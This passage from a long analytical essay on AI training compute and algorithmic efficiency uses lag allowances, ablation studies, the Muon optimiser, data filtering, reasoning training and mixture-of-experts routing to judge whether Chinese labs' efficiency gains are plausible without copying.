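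To test a particular model, an analyst should use the date of the comparison model and treat these averages only as a check. The choice of benchmarks can change the allowance substantially because it determines which older model counts as equal. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is equal to GPT-5, the lag is eight months, and at a rate of 10x a year the allowance is 4.6x. If it is equal to GPT-5.4, the lag is two months and the allowance is 1.5x.

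### What a three-month mistake does

Adding three months to the lag multiplies the allowance by r^(3/12), however long the original lag. That factor is 1.3 when the rate r is 3 a year, 1.8 at 10 a year and 2.1 at 20 a year. The table assumes a tenfold compute shortfall and a true lag of seven months, and shows the factor that remains unexplained if the analyst uses the correct lag or one that is three months too short or too long.

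| Rate (r) | Lag taken as 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 a year | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 a year | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year, the same model looks either quite suspicious or fairly ordinary, depending on the mistake. If it improves 3x a year, a large factor remains unexplained in every case, so the lag matters less than the rate at that pace.

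Mistakes of this size are easy to make. In Epoch AI's data, the best American score hardly changed between GPT-5, in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, in mid-November. Under the one-point rule, a Chinese model that scored 148.9 would count as having fallen behind in August, and one that scored 149.4 as having fallen behind in November. That half-point difference changes the date by more than three months, and the uncertainty on a single model's score is several points.

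Release dates also differ from the dates when labs finished their models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official launch on 7 April. Ho suspects that OpenAI had finished o1, the first reasoning model, some time before announcing it. If the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, the true lag is longer than the gap between release dates, and the follower has had more time to benefit from general progress.

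### One training run and a lab's whole budget

The shortfall in the test comes from comparing two training runs, but claims about Chinese labs often compare each side's total chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That estimate doesn't show how large any particular Chinese training run was. The Chinese industry's total is also uncertain, because some labs rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones.

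*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or reach as many customers. Similarly, a chip shortage limits a lab's experiments and its service to users before it prevents any single training run. Suppose a leader puts 10% of its compute into its final training run, and a follower with a tenth as much compute puts in 30%. The follower's run is then about a third as large as the leader's. The follower can only raise that share so far, because it also needs compute for experiments to find out what to train. Ho notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

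Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, and the error ranges overlap. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, the lag accounts for a factor of 3.0 and leaves a factor of 3.8 unexplained. The unexplained factor is 6.8 if the rate is 3-fold a year and 2.7 if it is 20-fold. Some of the unexplained gap is the small difference in capability, and some may be error in the figure for GPT-5.

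Comparing Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 instead would make the shortfall 86, because Grok 4 scored 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. But Grok 4 was probably trained inefficiently, so most of that gap isn't evidence against Moonshot.

### Whether a lab with a tenth of the compute can draw level

Ho's April 2026 essay for Epoch AI considers three ways that labs with around a tenth of the leaders' total compute might make up the difference: finding better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each can close the gap only if it helps these labs much more than it helps the leaders, because equal gains would leave the gap at tenfold.

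Poorer labs might out-innovate the leaders because they have talented researchers and strong reasons to save compute. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention and GRPO, a way of training models by trial and error that takes less compute. A failed experiment with an unusual design also wastes less compute when the run is small, so poorer labs may take more risks while the leaders stick to methods they trust.

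Ho nevertheless thinks the leaders have the advantage. Testing a new method takes compute, especially when researchers need to know whether it still works at scale. Scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer also favour larger runs. The leaders can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a roughly twofold difference even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Perhaps none of those discoveries required so much compute, but Ho finds it telling that the labs with the most compute made them.

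Copying is more promising, because the follower can avoid the leader's dead ends. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rough equivalent within seven months, knowing only the broad design. Ho estimates that the team's model took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, though it scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several labs also produced reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

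But copying takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Knowledge also flows to the leaders, who read academic papers, hire researchers from poorer labs and can study open models in detail. For a sense of scale, Ho looked to the economics literature, where one paper found that a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raises a company's own market value by 2% to 3%. Ho admits that market value is a poor stand-in for compute efficiency, but nothing in that literature suggests an effect as large as tenfold.

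Of the three, only training on a leader's outputs clearly favours the follower. Ho guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Ho concludes that a lab with a tenth of the compute probably can't match the leaders through efficiency, but doesn't rule it out, particularly if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

Ho also suspects that the gap in capability has stayed fairly constant because the gap in compute has. This can be checked roughly. Suppose the leader's training runs grow fourfold a year, about the recent pace, and both labs use the same methods, which improve by a factor of r a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute is then behind by the time it takes the leader's runs and methods together to improve tenfold:

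(4r)^(m/12) = 10

At r = 10, the predicted lag m is 7.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models, so followers would need almost no advantage of their own. At r = 3, the predicted lag is 11 months, so a follower that is only seven months behind has an advantage worth a factor of about 2.3. The lower rate is probably better here, because the high catch-up rates may already include what followers learn from the leaders' models. With the four-month lag of 2026, the follower's own advantage is larger, at 2.9 for r = 10 and 4.4 for r = 3, but still well below ten.

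### The case that scarcity forces efficiency

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View are more impressed by Chinese efficiency. In May 2026, after visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations, they argued in *Inside the Chinese AI labs* that American export controls had created a tougher competitor. The title of the Chinese version, Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), compares the labs with Toyota, which learned to build cars cheaply when steel and capital were scarce and then beat Detroit. Azhar and Petrovic put the capability that Chinese labs get from each unit of compute at 4 to 7 times what simple scaling laws predict.

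Azhar and Petrovic start with total compute. In 2023 the American AI industry had three times as much usable compute as China's, and by early 2026 it had nearly eight times as much. On that basis, Chinese labs at the end of 2025 had about as much compute as American labs had two years earlier. Chinese companies also use a lot of their compute to serve customers. If that takes half, what remains for training is roughly what American labs had in mid-2023. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, with training efficiency held constant, Chinese models should then be at least two years behind. DeepSeek put the actual lag at three to six months and CAISI put it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference between the expected and actual lag to efficiency.

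At 2 to 2.65 times a year, American training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 7 in about two years. The result is very sensitive to that growth rate. At fourfold a year, the pace of the largest training runs, two years of growth would be a factor of 16.

The assumption of constant efficiency matters most for judging suspicions of theft. Before any allowance for the time lag, the compute shortfall between Chinese labs and the American labs they had caught up with is a factor of 4 to 7. Some of that gap reflects ordinary progress that American labs made too. Dividing by seven months of such progress leaves the Chinese labs a separate efficiency advantage of 2 to 4 times if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 1 to 2 times if it improves tenfold. This is much closer to Ho's view than the original figure suggests. Ho doubts that efficiency can give a tenfold advantage over the leaders,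 and Azhar and Petrovic's numbers don't imply that it does.

Their other inputs are rough, and the errors don't all go in one direction. They estimate that China processes about 300 trillion tokens a day, while the official figure for March was just over 140 trillion. If customers use less compute than estimated, labs have more left for training and their efficiency is lower. Unreported chips would have the same effect. But China divides its compute among more developers than the United States does, which leaves less for any one lab to train with and would make its efficiency higher. The calculation also counts whatever Chinese labs gained by training on American models' answers as efficiency.

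Azhar and Petrovic also point to prices. Claude Opus 4.6 costs 11 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro for each token it reads and 28 times as much for each token it writes. That is a poor comparison if CAISI is right that Opus 4.6 is the much stronger model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These are all prices for using a model, which are only indirect evidence about what it took to train.

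The strongest part of their case is what they saw of how Chinese labs work. The labs compete fiercely, publish their methods and quickly adopt each other's. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in May 2024, and within about a year other Chinese developers had begun using it in their own models. Several labs accept a design change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. A shortage of chips probably does make this work more urgent, but American labs also have reasons to save compute. Microsoft and Anthropic have both said they lost revenue because they didn't have enough. Publishing also limits how long the advantage can last, since American labs can use the same methods on ten times as many chips.

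## What the measured gains consist of

If better methods cut compute requirements by a factor of 3 or 10 a year, researchers should be able to name the improvements and show that together they account for the gain. This looks difficult at the higher rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a factor of 10 a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient. Ho, whose best guess was a factor of 10, admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this seems crazy, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data, and that a few design changes may help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

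### Swapping the parts of a Transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to account for the whole gain estimated by Ho and colleagues. That estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They started with ablations, experiments that remove or swap one component to measure what it contributes. They built a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Then they measured how much compute each version needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The table shows the results. Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers, position encodings carry the order of the tokens, and activations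 are the non-linear functions inside each layer.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalisation) | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
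| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a 2017-style Transformer with the older activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. These figures come from curves fitted to many runs. Single runs give gains of 2.7 and 5.9 respectively, which are still below the products.

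Their explanation is an analogy with cars. A modern car with a Model T engine may run worse than the original Model T did, because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts. Similarly, an ablation measures how badly an old component fits a modern model, which overstates how much the new component improved the old design.

At this scale, the identifiable gains are small. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9 by rough figures from other research, namely 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens). The result, 76, is about 290 times smaller than 22,000. However, these runs took only around 10^15 FLOP, or about two seconds of work for the chip in the first section's example.

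### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Some of the missing factor probably comes from scale, as Byrnes suspected. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to roughly 20 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

The loss has a floor of 1.9, and α measures how quickly extra compute brings the loss down towards it. The modern Transformer has an A of 86.2 and an α of 0.093, while the LSTM has an A of 39.7 and an α of only 0.067. The 2017-style Transformer has an α of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one, so the changes since 2017 help about equally at every size.

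Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute shows how the Transformer's advantage grows:

C_LSTM / C_Transformer ∝ C_Transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_Transformer^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to the compute that notable models used in 2017 and got a factor of 77, not far from the 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the Transformer.

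The other scale-dependent improvement is the Chinchilla rule for splitting compute between parameters and text. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using more of the compute for parameters and less for text. The two recommendations give similar results for small runs but diverge for large ones. By the formula in the MIT paper, switching to the Chinchilla split gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about a 7-fold gain at 10^23. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, which nobody can check for many models.

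For 2023, the team used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models at the time. The gains at that scale are 352 for replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla split, and 2.6 for everything else, including the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The team had already reduced the 2.6 to allow for overlap between components. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total in logarithms, which is the fair way to divide gains that multiply. A factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 remains unexplained. Data selection, tokenisers, many small improvements that nobody tested, or an error in the fitted exponents could each explain it.

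The errors could be large, because the biggest LSTM run used less than 10^17 FLOP. Reaching 2023 compute means extrapolating across five more orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's essay calls heroic. The difference between the two exponents might also change with scale. If it were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. The whole project ran on eight older chips, and its final experiments took three days.

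I am more confident that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale than I am about how large it becomes. The advantage already grows within the range the team measured, and earlier work on speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

### Which baseline counts

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size, with compute growing about fourfold a year. Measured against LSTMs, the models' efficiency improves by 63% a year, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with size. But every model is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the yearly improvement is zero when ordinary Transformers are the baseline.

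The efficiency gains of a lab under suspicion should be measured against the methods used to train the comparison model. Any serious competitor since 2022 has used Transformers and known the Chinchilla result, so those two changes give the lab no advantage, even though they make up most of the gain since 2012.

Measuring from the 2017 Transformer instead gives a rate more relevant to current labs. The Chinchilla split and the smaller improvements together give a gain of 3.7 × 2.6, or about 9.6 times over six years, which is roughly 1.5 times a year. Including the rough figures for data and tokenisers raises this to at most 1.9 times a year. Both rates are well below 3 times a year and leave out post-training.

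Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports, using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper, that methods became 21,400 times as efficient with the growth in compute that actually happened, but only 155 times as efficient at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The second figure applies to a university group with a few chips, but not to a lab like Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 took more than 400 times the compute at which the MIT team calculated its total of 3,360, and even what such a lab calls a small run is large enough for a Transformer to beat an LSTM by a huge margin.

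### Methods that need compute and methods that don't

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ask whether a country with few chips could keep improving its models. They call advances that help mainly in large training runs compute-dependent, and the rest compute-independent. From the original papers, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 1.7 times for rotary position encoding and 1.67 times for layer normalisation.

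They also trained copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The gain is the number of steps the plain model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
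|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data during the attention calculation, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention and sparse attention simplify how a model uses earlier tokens. They hurt the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, which Sanderson and colleagues take as a sign that these techniques depend on compute.

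This is weak evidence, because neither method ever beat the plain model. Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run, which training loss does not measure. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so a gain of 3.5 may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, which would favour rich labs. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP, roughly seven orders of magnitude below the largest current runs. If the commenter is right, a lab with a few thousand chips has plenty of compute to find similar methods. Josephson's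 best counterargument is that the experiments leading labs now call small use dozens or hundreds of chips, which is enough to show which methods will work at scale.

### Muon and the cost of each training step

An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. Most labs have used AdamW, which keeps a running average of the recent corrections to each parameter and divides it by their typical size, so that every parameter gets its own step size. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once:

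1. It averages recent corrections into a matrix M.
2. In principle, it splits M into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions of change and Σ holds the strength of each one. A few directions usually dominate.
3. It discards Σ and uses UVᵀ as the update, so that every direction gets the same strength.

An exact split would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeating this calculation, usually five times:

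X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

It consists only of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly.

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes Moonshot's attempt to train large models with Muon. At first, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew, because the parameters became too large. The team fixed this by adding weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and by rescaling the updates so that matrices of different shapes moved at similar speeds. Muon then needed about 52% of AdamW's training FLOP to reach the same performance, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE*, a 2025 paper on smaller models, found a similar range of 48% to 52%.

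Careful comparisons have since found smaller gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, all tuned equally thoroughly, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. None trained more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for the largest model. The paper also traced some of the larger claims to poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made it twice as fast, so a new optimiser could look twice as fast as AdamW just because AdamW hadn't been tuned.

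*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a different ranking, with two variants of AdamW well ahead of Muon on a model with 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the amount of text per training step and to how thoroughly each team tuned its settings. In that benchmark the original Muon got worse as models grew but Moonshot's version did not, which supports Moonshot's claim that it fixed the scaling problem.

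Using fewer operations also doesn't always reduce training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison that used equal amounts of data. Measured by wall-clock time, AdamW was ahead on language models, because the standard version of Muon spent over half of the training time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues cite work that gets this overhead below 10%, so a lab with good engineers can probably avoid most of it.

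None of these tests used a model as large as the leading ones. The best evidence at that size is that labs with few chips keep choosing Muon. Moonshot used a variant of it for Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among later models trained with Muon. A range of 1.1 to 1.9 seems reasonable for the gain. DeepSeek-V3 came out before Moonshot's paper and used AdamW, so Muon explains none of its efficiency.

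### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast article by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, compares the gains from data with the gains from model design. It uses one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger set that its makers selected with a classifier that predicts which pages improve a model.

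They trained models on combinations of these datasets and recipes with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They didn't compare losses because the lowest achievable loss differs between datasets. At the largest budget, six years of better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, or about 1.5 per year, and six years of better recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.24 per year.

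Patel and Han list several reasons why their figures are lower than the threefold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues. Some recipe changes only help in large runs, they left out tokenisers, and other benchmarks would reward other kinds of data. They also warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it went into keeping very large runs stable, which doesn't save compute in small runs that would have been stable anyway.

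Other comparisons of data give smaller gains. The paper that introduced DCLM-Baseline, a popular filtered set of web text, claimed that it made training 10 times as efficient. But Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets in that paper were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. They use 3 as an upper limit for the gain from data.

Filtering helps small training runs more than large ones. DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters of varying strictness to a sample of the archive and trained models of many sizes on the results. Unfiltered text gave the worst models when compute was low, but the best ones when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes over the text. Large models can apparently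 learn from pages that a filter would remove without being harmed by the low-quality text. Mohri and colleagues predict that the full archive could give better models than a moderately filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Filtering should therefore still help every lab today, but it should help those with the most compute less. That makes it one of the few gains that favour labs with less compute. The gain is also hard to see from outside, because labs seldom publish their training data.

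Text written by other models is another, probably larger, source of gains. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Labs have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they care about. Tramel (2026) adds in *Synthetic data powering pretraining* that mixture-of-experts models run short of natural text sooner, because the amount they need grows with their total parameters, not only the active ones.

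Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from with 3% of the training compute, a reduction of more than 30-fold. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, as training compute figures normally do.

### Reasoning training

In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science, with little extra training compute. OpenAI had trained it to work through problems step by step using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much pre-training compute the same improvement would have taken without this training. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning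 models, read off the compute that matched o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. The gains on two sets of mathematics problems, and between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, centred on a factor of 10 but ranged from 1 to 100. These numbers are rough because nobody outside the labs knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and because the method doesn't account for other improvements made in the meantime.

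Part of this gain comes from moving computation from training to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effects of training and longer thinking. Each accounted for a factor of about 3, or about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Thinking longer made the answers 10 to 20 times as long, and the user or developer pays for that extra computation each time the model answers this way.

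The gain is also uneven. Ho and Berg found no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, including one on creative writing. Reasoning helped most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

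Reasoning training took little compute only at first. Ho and Berg estimate that it added less than 20% to the compute of the models they studied. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* notes that compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and that at such a pace it would soon match the largest training runs. A developer that copied the idea early got most of the benefit with very little compute. The developer also needed a good model to start from, because reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers if the model sometimes produces them. Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving much sooner under this kind of training.

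### Adding up the gains for a small training run

The table compares the product of the separate gains with the gain researchers measured when they made all the changes together. The combined figure for Patel and Han is their joint rate of 1.57 a year over six years.

| Experiment | Product of separate gains | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |
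| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 Transformer to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data from 2019 to 2025 | 44 | 15 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, three changes, smaller model | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, three changes, larger model | 1.92 | 1.80 |

In the three broader comparisons, the combined gain was only a little over a third of the product of the separate gains. The gains from the three changes that Sanderson and colleagues tested hardly overlapped, perhaps because the changes affect different parts of the model. Patel and Han's result is surprising because they describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, meaning that adding the two effects predicts benchmark scores well. But raising a score slightly takes a lot of compute, so a small shortfall in score can correspond to a large shortfall in compute.

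A lab trying to match a year-old model might expect roughly the following efficiency gains. Better recipes and data give a factor of about 1.6, the joint yearly rate in Patel and Han's experiments. Muon gives 1.1 to 1.9 if the older model used AdamW. If the older model doesn't reason, reasoning training gives about another factor of 3 on mathematics and science, and longer thinking during use adds more. Multiplying the highest of these factors gives about 9 against an older model without reasoning and about 3 against one with it. Both figures are upper limits because the gains probably overlap. Mixture-of-experts can add to them, but only if the older model lacks it.

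Published methods can therefore explain efficiency gains of 3x a year, but not 10x or 20x, except in a year that includes a change as big as reasoning training. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from training data that labs don't describe, including text generated by larger models.

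## Mixture-of-experts: fewer operations per token

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token, according to its technical report (DeepSeek, 2024). It is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, so part of it consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

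Researchers published the mixture-of-experts idea in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and others built it into a language model in 2017, so a lab doesn't need a rival's secrets to use it.

### How a token reaches its experts

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. Attention combines a token's information with that of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters and do most of the arithmetic, so MoE designs replace those. DeepSeek's version comes from Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, who start from the standard method:

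1. The token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, u. A small component called the router holds a list of the same length, e_i, for each expert i.
2. The router multiplies u by each e_i and converts the results into scores, s_i, that add up to 1. A high score means that the expert suits the token.
3. The layer picks the K experts with the highest scores, and each of them processes the token. The other experts do nothing.
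4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its score, sums the results and adds them to u.

Written as a formula, with the sum running over the K chosen experts:

output = u + Σ s_i × expert_i(u)

During training, the correction for a token's error adjusts only the experts that processed that token, so each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. With 16 experts and K = 2, a token uses an eighth of the expert parameters for both the prediction and the correction.

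### Many small experts and a few shared ones

Earlier MoE models typically had 8 or 16 large experts in each layer and used one or two per token. Dai and colleagues saw two problems with this. Each expert has to handle many unrelated kinds of text, and several experts learn the same common knowledge.

DeepSeekMoE made two changes. It used "fine-grained" experts, splitting each expert into m smaller ones and activating m times as many. This keeps the number of parameters and operations the same but allows far more combinations. For example, there are 120 ways to choose 2 of 16 experts, but about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 of 64. It also made some experts shared, so that they process every token regardless of the router's scores. Shared experts can hold common knowledge, which lets the others specialise.

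To test the design, Dai and colleagues trained small models on the same 100 billion tokens and measured their loss on the Pile, a public collection of text. Switch Transformer and GShard are earlier MoE designs.

| Model | Experts used per token | Operations per 2,000 tokens (trillions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | – | 2.9 | 2.060 |
| Switch Transformer | 1 of 16 | 2.9 | 1.881 |
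| GShard | 2 of 16 | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 2 of 16 | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared and 7 of 63 others | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| Dense model with 16 times the feed-forward parameters | all 16 | 24.6 | 1.806 |

DeepSeekMoE matched the enlarged GShard with about a quarter fewer operations, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.35 over the older MoE design. This figure is relevant if the comparison model is an older MoE.

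The ablations tested the two changes separately. Adding one shared expert to GShard improved most benchmark scores, and splitting the experts into halves and then quarters improved overall performance each time. The number of shared experts hardly affected the loss, which was 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 with one, two and four. When the team switched off the shared expert in a finished model and let the router choose one more of the other experts, the loss rose to 2.414. This shows only that the finished model depended on its shared expert. It doesn't prove that shared experts are irreplaceable, as Dai and colleagues conclude, because a model trained without one might do just as well.

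Later work supports that doubt. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained over 2,000 models and found that adding a shared expert left performance the same or made it worse in every configuration. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared experts, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese. The model uses 8 of 128 small experts for each token.

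The case for small experts has held up better. In *Slicing and Dicing*, the best expert size fell as models grew, from between a quarter and a half of a normal feed-forward network at 50 million active parameters to an eighth or less at 300 million. But the paper also found that splitting a dense network into smaller parts and keeping them all active made performance worse. The benefit comes mainly from having more parameters in total than any one token uses.

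### Keeping all the experts busy

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets slightly more tokens early on gets more training, so it improves faster and the router sends it even more tokens. In the worst case, called routing collapse, most experts barely train and their parameters go unused.

Imbalance also wastes time, because experts usually sit on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. Some systems cap how many tokens an expert can take, and any extra tokens skip the layer. A common cap is twice the average load, which leaves at least half of the reserved capacity idle, and some tokens still skip the layer.

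The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = α × Σ f_i × P_i

Here f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is the average score the router gave it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest when the router gives high scores to experts that are already busy, so training pushes those scores down. If α is too small, the imbalance remains, but if it is too large, the router balances the load by sending tokens to less suitable experts, and the model's predictions get worse. Dai and colleagues used an α of only 0.001 for their 16-billion-parameter model because larger values hurt its performance.

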